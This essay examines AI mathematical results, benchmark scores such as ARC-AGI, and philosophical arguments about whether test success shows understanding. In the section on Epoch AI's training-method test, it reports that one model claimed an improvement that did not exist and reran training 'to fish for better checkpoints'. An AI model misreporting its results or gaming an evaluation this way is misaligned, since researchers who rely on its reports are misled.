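The origin of a method can also be in dispute. In September, OpenAI announced that a smooth outside force can make the speed of a fluid infinite under the Navier–Stokes equations. A day earlier, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had announced a related result for the Euler equations, obtained with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (Live Science, 2026) reports Buckmaster's claim that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of this work, and OpenAI's denial that it had seen it. *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* (Guillen, 2026) notes that Buckmaster gave considerable credit to ideas of the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. If OpenAI's proof uses the same method,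 an important part of that method comes from those two, however it reached the model.

### Which problems models solve

In his August post, Gowers tries to explain why models had solved these problems and not others. Most of their famous results were counterexamples, including those to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra and to Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. So perhaps models are just good at finding counterexamples.

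Gowers doubts this, because it is surprisingly hard to define a counterexample. Logical form can't distinguish one from a theorem. Vinogradov proved that every large enough odd number is the sum of three primes, and Gluskin proved that in every dimension n there are two spaces, each with its own way of measuring length, that differ by at least a fixed multiple of n. Both statements have the form "there is a number such that, for every n, there exist …", yet mathematicians call Vinogradov's result a theorem and Gluskin's an example. Proving a general theorem also involves looking for things that exist, such as an intermediate property that follows from the assumptions and implies the conclusion, so a special talent for existence statements ought to help with nearly all of mathematics.

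One could also define a counterexample as an object that refutes something people had good reason to believe. Two of the best-known results would hardly qualify under that definition, because few if any experts strongly believed that all groups were sofic, and opinion on the Ramsey number was divided.

Gowers suggests that models benefit from knowing a lot of mathematics and from being fast enough to fail many times. If so, they should do well wherever the best method is to try many ideas, not necessarily new ones, until one works. Some ways of finding an example suit this approach, such as going through standard objects or choosing one at random and proving that it probably works. Others require judging whether an attempt is making progress. A mathematician might guess an object, work out why it fails, and use the reason to make a better guess, or might try to prove the opposite and see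 where the proof breaks down.

Gowers calls this sense of direction a "nose". It matters more the faster a search grows. A search with ten options at each of twelve steps has a trillion paths. Someone who can reliably discard all but two options at each step has only 4,096 to try. A fast computer can make up for a poor sense of direction in a small search but not in a very large one.

Gowers's evidence for this gap comes partly from using GPT-5.6 Pro on open problems. It often reported that it had reduced the question to a narrower one, but after several such reductions there was still no obvious progress. One possible cause is that published proofs leave out dead ends, so models trained on them get few examples of unpromising ideas. Reinforcement learning may supply some of these missing examples through the model's own failed attempts. Gowers suggests penalizing dead ends as well as rewarding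 solutions.

This is more of a thoughtful guess than a tested theory, as Gowers acknowledges. It is hard to test because a model that produces a deep-looking idea may have found it in an obscure paper. Gowers proposes giving weaker models, partly shielded from the mathematical literature, a carefully designed set of problems to see which ones they solve. If a model produced a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, which used a method unlike anything Gowers had thought of trying, that would be convincing evidence that models had overcome the limitation.

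The August pattern that Gowers set out to explain has since weakened. Anthropic's November proof that VP ≠ VNP is a theorem about every small circuit of a certain type, not a counterexample. The 3-SAT algorithm fits the pattern better because it is a constructed object that refutes a widely held belief.

Language models may owe some of their successes to experts' mistaken beliefs. A reader's comment on Logic Matters' *On the mathematical abilities of LLMs* quotes Gowers's remark that people may have missed the counterexample to the unit distance conjecture because they thought the conjecture was true. If so, the model that found it needed only to spend time on a possibility that human experts had neglected. OpenAI says it was a general-purpose reasoning model, not one trained specifically for mathematics.

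### Many attempts and one success

In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Terence Tao describes "a lot of throwing things at the wall to see what sticks". This can take a lot of computation. Live Science reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result for 88 hours. If all of them ran the whole time, their combined running time was about 100 years.

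If each of 10,000 agents independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a proof, at least one will succeed about 63% of the time. A computer can check the proofs, so nobody needs to read the failures. This is the pass@k calculation on a much larger scale, and it shows how a model that almost always fails on a single attempt can still solve a problem. Most of the tests of riddles, operators and number puzzles measure a model's success rate on a single answer, so their scores are not comparable with these results.

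However, luck alone can't explain a long, correct proof the way it can explain a correct three-digit competition answer, because every step of the proof has to be right. Some agent must have been able to produce the argument, even if it rarely did.

Companies also choose which results to announce. Readers can't calculate a success rate from a list of ten solved problems without knowing how many the model attempted, and companies rarely publish their failures. Gowers gives an indirect reason to think there are many failures. Models work so much faster than people that they would have produced far more results if they were also better at every part of mathematics.

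### Inventing a training method

Many ideas in science take long, noisy experiments to evaluate, whereas a proof is easy to check. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of this harder case, in which the research group Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better way of training a language model that had already learned from text. Epoch AI used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes, as the standard of comparison. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments and no internet access.

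On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over the starting point. But it made training much slower, and at similar training times it achieved 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method produced no improvement, although the model claimed one.

Both models also repeated almost identical training runs, which makes a good score by chance more likely. If scores are normally distributed, the best of ten runs of an unchanged method will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's mean. In Fable 5's transcript, the reruns are described as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Trying many times works in mathematics because the check is exact, but when the check is noisy, picking the best result also selects for luck.

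Two newer models did better, but their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO, without mentioning where the method came from. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. The newer models may have done better because they recalled a published method instead of inventing one, but they may also be better at research in general.

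The newer models still fell short of the original paper's result, and so did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the paper. Much of the difficulty was therefore in carrying out a known idea, so a lack of new ideas can't fully explain the first two models' low scores. The test also had only one target method. Prime Intellect got a similar result when it had models, including Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, look for improvements to a training procedure without internet access. No run produced a fundamentally new method, and the best entries used components similar to those in the literature.

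### Puzzles whose rules the solver must find

The ARC-AGI tests, devised by the researcher François Chollet, use small problems that are new to the solver. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to apply it to another grid. For example, the rule might be to fill each closed outline with the color of the dot inside it. ARC-AGI-2 includes only puzzles that at least two people had solved within two attempts.

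*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results of this year's contest, released on December 4. The best entry scored 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, up from 24.03% for last year's winner, and three other teams passed 85%. The puzzles are private and the entries run offline, so the entries could not plausibly have retrieved the answers.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on an open Qwen model. Several agents separately write and test programs that might express the hidden rule, and another agent then inspects their solutions and revises the proposed answers. The system scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard, using four modest GPUs for twelve hours. A program can reproduce every example through a shortcut that fails on the new grid, so a score this high means that the system usually found a rule that also worked there.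 But the score is for the whole system, including the testing and revising that Frieder designed around the model.

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the grids with small games that have no instructions or stated goal. The player has to work out the rules and how to win by pressing buttons and seeing what changes. The score compares the number of actions a model uses with the number human players needed, so a model that wins through a lot of trial and error scores badly. To get full marks, a model must finish every level about as efficiently as a good human player seeing the game for the first time.

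The same model can get very different scores on these games, depending on how much of its earlier work it retains. The official software originally discarded a model's private reasoning after every action and later dropped the oldest actions too. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in that setup. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that its score rose to 38.3%, while it produced a sixth as much output, when it kept its reasoning and condensed old material. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that, with these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. Its weights had not changed, so much of the earlier failure came from losing what it had already worked out.

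Newer models have nearly exhausted the test in favorable conditions:

| System | Setup | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Original software, public games | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Keeps its reasoning, public games | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard setup | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider adapter | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider adapter | 100% |
| Winning contest entry | Offline | 72.56% |

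ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* puts the cost of the 62.7% run at $26,000. The standard setup lets the model carry forward notes it selects. EconoTimes (2026) reports that OpenAI's announcement featured the higher score, which came from a separate setup called a provider adapter. The 37-point gap makes it risky to treat either score as a measure of the model alone.

In Frieder's system for ARC-AGI-3, each agent tests an idea about the game with a short sequence of actions, then records confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts in files that it can consult later. The system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard, running on one GPU for nine hours. It did not train any weights on the test games, so whatever it learned about a game's rules had to be in its context or its files.

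Results on ARC-AGI games are better evidence of working out new rules than results on the truth-table tests, which gave the model every rule in advance. But the individual rules may still be familiar. Thousands of published games have keys, doors and movable blocks, and a model could recognize these and reuse what it knows about them, as Gemini recognized some of the disguised planning problems. An ARC-AGI game also makes it obvious that the player has something to discover, whereas the familiar wording of an altered riddle suggests an answer before the reader has checked the question.

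## What success and failure can show about understanding

Judging from a test score whether a model understands what it is doing requires assumptions that the score can't establish by itself. This applies both when a perfect score on the ARC-AGI games suggests that the model understands and when a silly answer to an altered riddle suggests that it doesn't.

### From a correct answer to understanding

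The argument from success has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The model answered the test questions correctly.
2. Anything that answers these questions correctly would also answer other questions of the same kind correctly.
3. Anything that answers every question of that kind correctly understands the subject.
4. Therefore, the model understands the subject.

Researchers can usually check that a model's answers were right, but they also have to rule out luck. On the BLIF problems, for example, a model could score 88% by always answering "False". It is harder to justify inferring from the test questions how a model will do on other questions, even though every school exam relies on the same kind of inference.

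Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain why this step works for people in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that gives 1 to texts that are valid uses of the concept under that interpretation and 0 to all others. The correct interpretation is f\*. A keystone is a minimal set of questions such that any person whose f agrees with f\* on those questions also agrees with it on all others. Short keystones exist because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one question can expose the mistake.

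Language models may misunderstand concepts in ways that people rarely do. A student who can evaluate add(square(double(n)), 1) modulo 10 for all ten digits almost certainly knows how to double and square. A network could give the same answers from a ten-entry table without knowing how to do either. Few exams for people check for this, because few people would answer that way.

### Block's lookup machine

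Even correct answers to every possible question might not show understanding. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that passes the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden respondent for, say, an hour. Only a finite number of different conversations can be typed in an hour, so programmers could in principle list every one in which one party always replies sensibly. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge's next message, it looks for conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on.

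Block's machine replies sensibly to anything, but he says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because its programmers thought of every reply. He compares it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The games are brilliant, but they are no evidence that the person copying the moves can play chess. Block concludes that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

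An obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block starts from an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words and assumes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. A conversation of 100 such sentences could then go 10¹⁵⁰⁰ ways, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that he is challenging a definition of intelligence as the capacity to converse sensibly, and that a machine that is only logically possible is enough to refute a definition. Amending the definition to exclude systems whose resources grow this fast would concede Block's point, because it would add a condition on how the system works inside. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, argues that the machine's linguistic behavior, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

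Block's reply works against a definition, but for an actual model the size of the list matters a great deal. Two 32-digit numbers can form about 10⁶⁴ different addition problems, so the 350,000-parameter network that learned to add such numbers can't have stored the answers. If a model had stored the answers to half of all problems of some kind, retrieval alone would get all 20 of a randomly chosen set right about once in a million tries. Testing a model on a random sample from a large enough set of problems can therefore rule out retrieval without looking inside the model.

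Success on a test can't rule out pattern reuse, because a few tricks can cover a huge number of cases. Block anticipated this problem, noting that people misread sentences, get bored and ramble, so a machine that only had to converse as well as most people might manage with a fairly small store of conversations and a "bag of tricks". The tricks could resemble those of Joseph Weizenbaum's program from the 1960s, which imitated a psychiatrist by responding to keywords such as "father". The arithmetic heuristics inside Llama3-8B are a much more capable bag of tricks. A test can reveal such tricks only if it includes problems on which they fail.

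### From a wrong answer to a missing ability

The argument from failure is that the model failed a test that anything with the ability would have passed, so the model lacks the ability. Sometimes the failure itself is doubtful, as when an output limit cuts off the answer, or when Claude Sonnet 4 worked through a chain of operators correctly but gave the wrong final answer. More often, the doubtful premise is that anything with the ability would have passed.

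Cognitive scientists distinguish competence from performance, following the linguist Noam Chomsky. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) describes competence as what a system knows and performance as what it does when a situation calls for that knowledge. An English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they may just have poor control of their hands. When infants watch puppet shows, they look longer at objects that float without support, which suggests they expected the objects to fall.

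Changing the test can also help confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees that grow up among people don't learn to speak, but that may be because their vocal tracts are unsuited to speech. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with human parents and taught it American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Because signing doesn't require a voice, this failure was much better evidence that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

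Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, apply the distinction between performance and competence to language models. They define performance as how closely behavior matches a standard of success, and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under fair testing conditions. They complain that researchers often take a model's failures as proof of incompetence but rarely take its successes as proof of competence. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) likewise points out that a system can fail despite having competence or succeed without it, though it adds that many cognitive scientists doubt the distinction is absolute.

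Millière and Rathkopf name three obstacles that can hide a model's competence. One is an extra task that the test adds by accident. For example, a model asked which of two sentences is better English must judge grammar explicitly, as well as know that "every child has studied" is right and "every child have studied" is wrong. Hu and Frank instead compared the probabilities that models gave to the two sentences, and this direct measure often gave better results. Similarly, according to *Agentic Large Language Models (2026)*, a model that can't answer in the format required by a test about other people's beliefs may still show the relevant competence in the probabilities it gives to different completions.

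Another obstacle is a lack of computation, as when a model has to answer without a chain of thought. The last is interference from a competing mechanism. In one experiment, a small transformer had already formed a general circuit for modular addition, but memorized answers kept disturbing its output until later training removed them. Millière and Rathkopf argue that an ability this easily disturbed still counts as one, because the general mechanism exists and researchers can isolate it. This is convincing for a small network whose circuit has been identified, but hidden competence in a commercial model is only a guess until somebody finds the circuit.

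### Comparable conditions for people and models

Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models at making verbs agree with their subjects in recursively nested sentences. In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are rusty", for instance, "are" has to match "keys" and "holds" has to match "man". But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models got only the sentences. When Lampinen gave the models a prompt with a few examples, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had seen.

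Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fair, based on studies of image classifiers. Researchers can give the machine human limits, give people the machine's limits, or adapt the task to each. One study used patterns that look like noise to people but that a classifier labels as objects such as a crossword puzzle. The classifier can only assign labels from a fixed list. When people also had to choose from such a list, they agreed with the classifier's labels more often than chance would predict.

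Some differences survive fair testing. In a study that Firestone discusses, nine image networks could learn whether two shapes touch or whether one encloses the other, but they stayed at or near chance on whether two shapes are the same. People's blurrier vision can't explain this, since people did better, and both sides had the same two possible answers. (These were older networks for images, so the result says nothing about whether current language models can detect sameness, which Llama3-70B did with repeated words.)

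People also need to be tested, because critics tend to overestimate them. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses "anthropofabulation" to mean judging other minds against an inflated idea of human competence. *Language Models as Models of Language (2024)* notes that this can mean demanding near-perfect accuracy from a network while ignoring human mistakes. People solved only about half of the scrambled-alphabet analogies with a step of two places. Few would conclude from this that people can't reason by analogy, but critics might well conclude that about a model with the same score.

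A defender of the model can blame some obstacle for any failure. If "fair conditions" just means conditions in which the model succeeds, no test could ever count against it. Researchers can avoid this problem by removing the suspected obstacle and testing again, as they did with infants and with Nim. GPT-4o stopped misapplying TARN once it could show its steps, so its earlier failures were like the infants'. In the tests on new automata, many failures on hard problems persisted even with the most detailed hints. Those failures are closer to Nim's, though a longer chain of thought or a better prompt might still have changed the result.

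### Correct definitions, wrong applications

Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models can use the concepts they define. They asked seven models to define 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, none of which is current. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time.

For each concept that a model had defined correctly, the researchers asked it to decide whether an example fit the concept, write a new example under certain constraints, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit. They call a failure after a correct definition a potemkin, after the fake villages of Russian legend. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that the first and third lines of an ABAB poem rhyme. But when it had to fill in a missing word that rhymed with "out", it chose "soft". When the researchers asked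 whether the two words rhyme, it correctly answered that they don't.

| Task | Published rate | Wrong answers | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying examples | 0.55 | 28% | 24% to 33% |
| Writing examples | 0.40 | 40% | 23% to 62% |
| Editing examples | 0.40 | 40% | 29% to 52% |

The published rate for classifying is twice the share of wrong answers, because Mancoridis and colleagues rescaled it so that guessing scores 1. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that this inflates the numbers and makes them harder to read. The post then mistakenly halves all three rates, though the paper doubled only the one for classifying. Gemini 2.0's rate for writing game-theory examples, for instance, was 1.00 with a standard error of zero, so all its attempts were wrong, not half. In the conference proceedings, Mancoridis and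 colleagues give the overall classifying rate as 0.44, but the rates for the seven models are unchanged there and average 0.55.

A more serious objection in the post is that the study has no human baseline. The argument holds only if people who can define a concept can also use it, yet students often memorize definitions they can't apply. Mancoridis and colleagues answer with selected examples of mistakes that people who understand the concept would not make. These examples show that some of the models' errors are strange, but they don't show how often people would fail the same tasks.

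Some of the errors may also come from the answer key. For the psychological biases, models had to say whether the writer of a Reddit post showed a particular bias, and the key was the majority view of three psychologists. Models disagreed with the key about 35% of the time on these posts, compared with about 21% in game theory, where the answers are less a matter of opinion. DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model of the seven, was wrong on 41% of the biases but only 9% of the game theory. In the writing task, a model could understand a literary technique and still fail by breaking one of the other conditions. For example, it might have to write an example of the technique that is about friendship, uses dialogue and contains the word "gravity".

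Mancoridis and colleagues considered whether one correct definition is too weak a test of understanding, and also required several correct classifications. This helped only modestly. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model then answered ten more questions correctly. Someone who is right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get all ten right only about 60% of the time.

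They also tested whether nine models contradict themselves by having each write examples and non-examples of a concept, then classify them in a new conversation. With the doubling removed, the models contradicted themselves 11% of the time. The contradictions were concentrated in GPT-4o (32%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (about 30%), while the other seven models averaged under 6%, with o3-mini under 2%.

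A further test had models write questions, answer them and grade their own answers, some of which they had tried to spoil with a subtle error. The grade was unexpected about 31% of the time. In one exchange, Claude correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked its answer wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call the 31% rate a lower bound on potemkins, because a model can also fail to notice its own errors. But it isn't strictly a lower bound on misunderstanding, because the test would also count a potemkin if a model failed to spoil an answer and then correctly marked it right.

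Even after these corrections, the study shows that a correct definition was poor evidence that these models could apply a concept. This is a reason to test whether a model can use a new operator instead of asking it to explain the operator. The study doesn't show how large the gap between defining and applying a concept is in people or in current models.

### What understanding might require

Some philosophers think that understanding is nothing more than reliable use. Block quotes Michael Dummett's view that a robot which behaved in the essential ways like a speaker of a language would know the language as much as a person does, however different its internal mechanisms. Mancoridis and colleagues also define understanding by behavior, saying that a model understands a concept if its interpretation of the concept, f, matches the correct one, f\*, everywhere. This definition makes understanding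 at least partly testable, but it also implies that a complete lookup table would understand everything in it.

Others require the right kind of internal process. In an earlier version of their paper, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) deny that a model with a giant table of memorized sums would be competent at addition, because it couldn't apply the table to new cases. Block's machine is harder to exclude because its list is complete, so one has to say what its process lacks. Block suggests a certain "richness", perhaps the use of general principles for learning and solving problems, but doesn't define the term.

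A more specific definition of understanding requires an internal model whose parts correspond to the parts of the problem. To compute add(square(double(2)), 1) modulo 10, the network would have to represent the intermediate 4, and changing that 4 to a 5 inside the network should change the answer from 7 to 6. Claude 3.5 Haiku passed a similar test when researchers replaced its internal representation of Texas with one of California, and it answered Sacramento instead of Austin. This definition is useful because a network that computes with the right parts should also work on problems nobody has tried, which past successes can't guarantee.

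Still others think that understanding takes more than reliable behavior and a good internal model. John Searle held that only beings capable of conscious states can have thoughts that are about anything, while admitting to having no way of demonstrating it. Block describes a computer that predicts everything a philosopher would type by calculating the paths of all the particles in the philosopher's body. It has an extremely accurate internal model, but in Block's opinion it is calculating paths and not doing philosophy. (One could reply that it has a model of the wrong thing.)

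The experiments on operators, puzzles and circuits don't bear on whether a model is conscious. Whether it has a procedure that works on every nested expression is a separate question. To answer it, researchers want to establish that the model uses the procedure reliably when the task changes, and the model's internal process is evidence about the cases they haven't tested.

### Mitchell and the case against a human yardstick

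Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who ran the scrambled-alphabet tests with Martha Lewis, is among the best-known skeptics about what test scores show. In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell calls AI an "alien intelligence" that works through non-human mechanisms, and argues that we lack adequate methods for measuring it. She wants to adapt the methods psychologists use to study babies and animals, which also can't simply explain their own thinking.

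The cautionary example in the interview is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do mathematics in the early 1900s. Hans tapped out answers with a hoof, and careful observers found no fraud. He was responding to small, unintended movements by the questioner, and he failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. Giving him more sums with a questioner who knew the answers would not have revealed this. Mitchell and Lewis applied the same logic to GPT-4 by scrambling the alphabet, and they took its drop in accuracy as evidence that it lacked a general ability.

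Millière and Rathkopf make the best case for the other side. They agree that models may work very differently from people, but deny that a different mechanism is necessarily worse. A model could add by a method that no person uses and still add any two numbers correctly. They call the assumption that different mechanisms are worse "mechanistic chauvinism". Their example is linguists who deny that models know syntax, even though models match human judgments of grammar and seem to represent sentence structure internally. They also think the scrambled alphabet test was unfair, because the counting it required was trivial for people but not for GPT-4.

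Both sides want controlled tests from psychology, and neither thinks that models must resemble people, but they disagree about how much a failure like GPT-4's proves. GPT-5.4 has since solved nearly all such analogies, so being a language model doesn't prevent a system from solving them. But a newer model's success can't show that GPT-4 had the ability. Mitchell seems right that ordinary scores are a poor measure of what a model can do in general, and Millière and Rathkopf seem right that an unfamiliar mechanism shouldn't count against a model.

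### Controls that make a success informative

A correct answer is much better evidence of a general procedure when the test includes these controls:

- Proof of novelty. The researchers draw problems at random from a set too large to store, or write them after the model's training has ended. A new name for an old rule isn't enough.
- Matched familiar versions. Each new problem has a familiar twin of the same length, with the same number of steps, so that only familiarity differs. Replacing every name in a planning problem does this well, whereas the new automata were also larger than the old ones.
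- Graded difficulty. Depth, length and the number of related elements rise separately, which helps to distinguish a few slips in a long calculation from a rule that stops working.
- Adequate output length. The researchers report how many answers hit the limit and repeat the test with a higher one.
- Human baselines. People get the same instructions, examples and chances to write things down as the model, and the report of the results includes their errors.
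- Internal evidence. Where the weights are available, researchers change an intermediate value and check that the answer changes as the procedure predicts. Finding the value with a probe isn't enough, as Millière and Rathkopf also warn.
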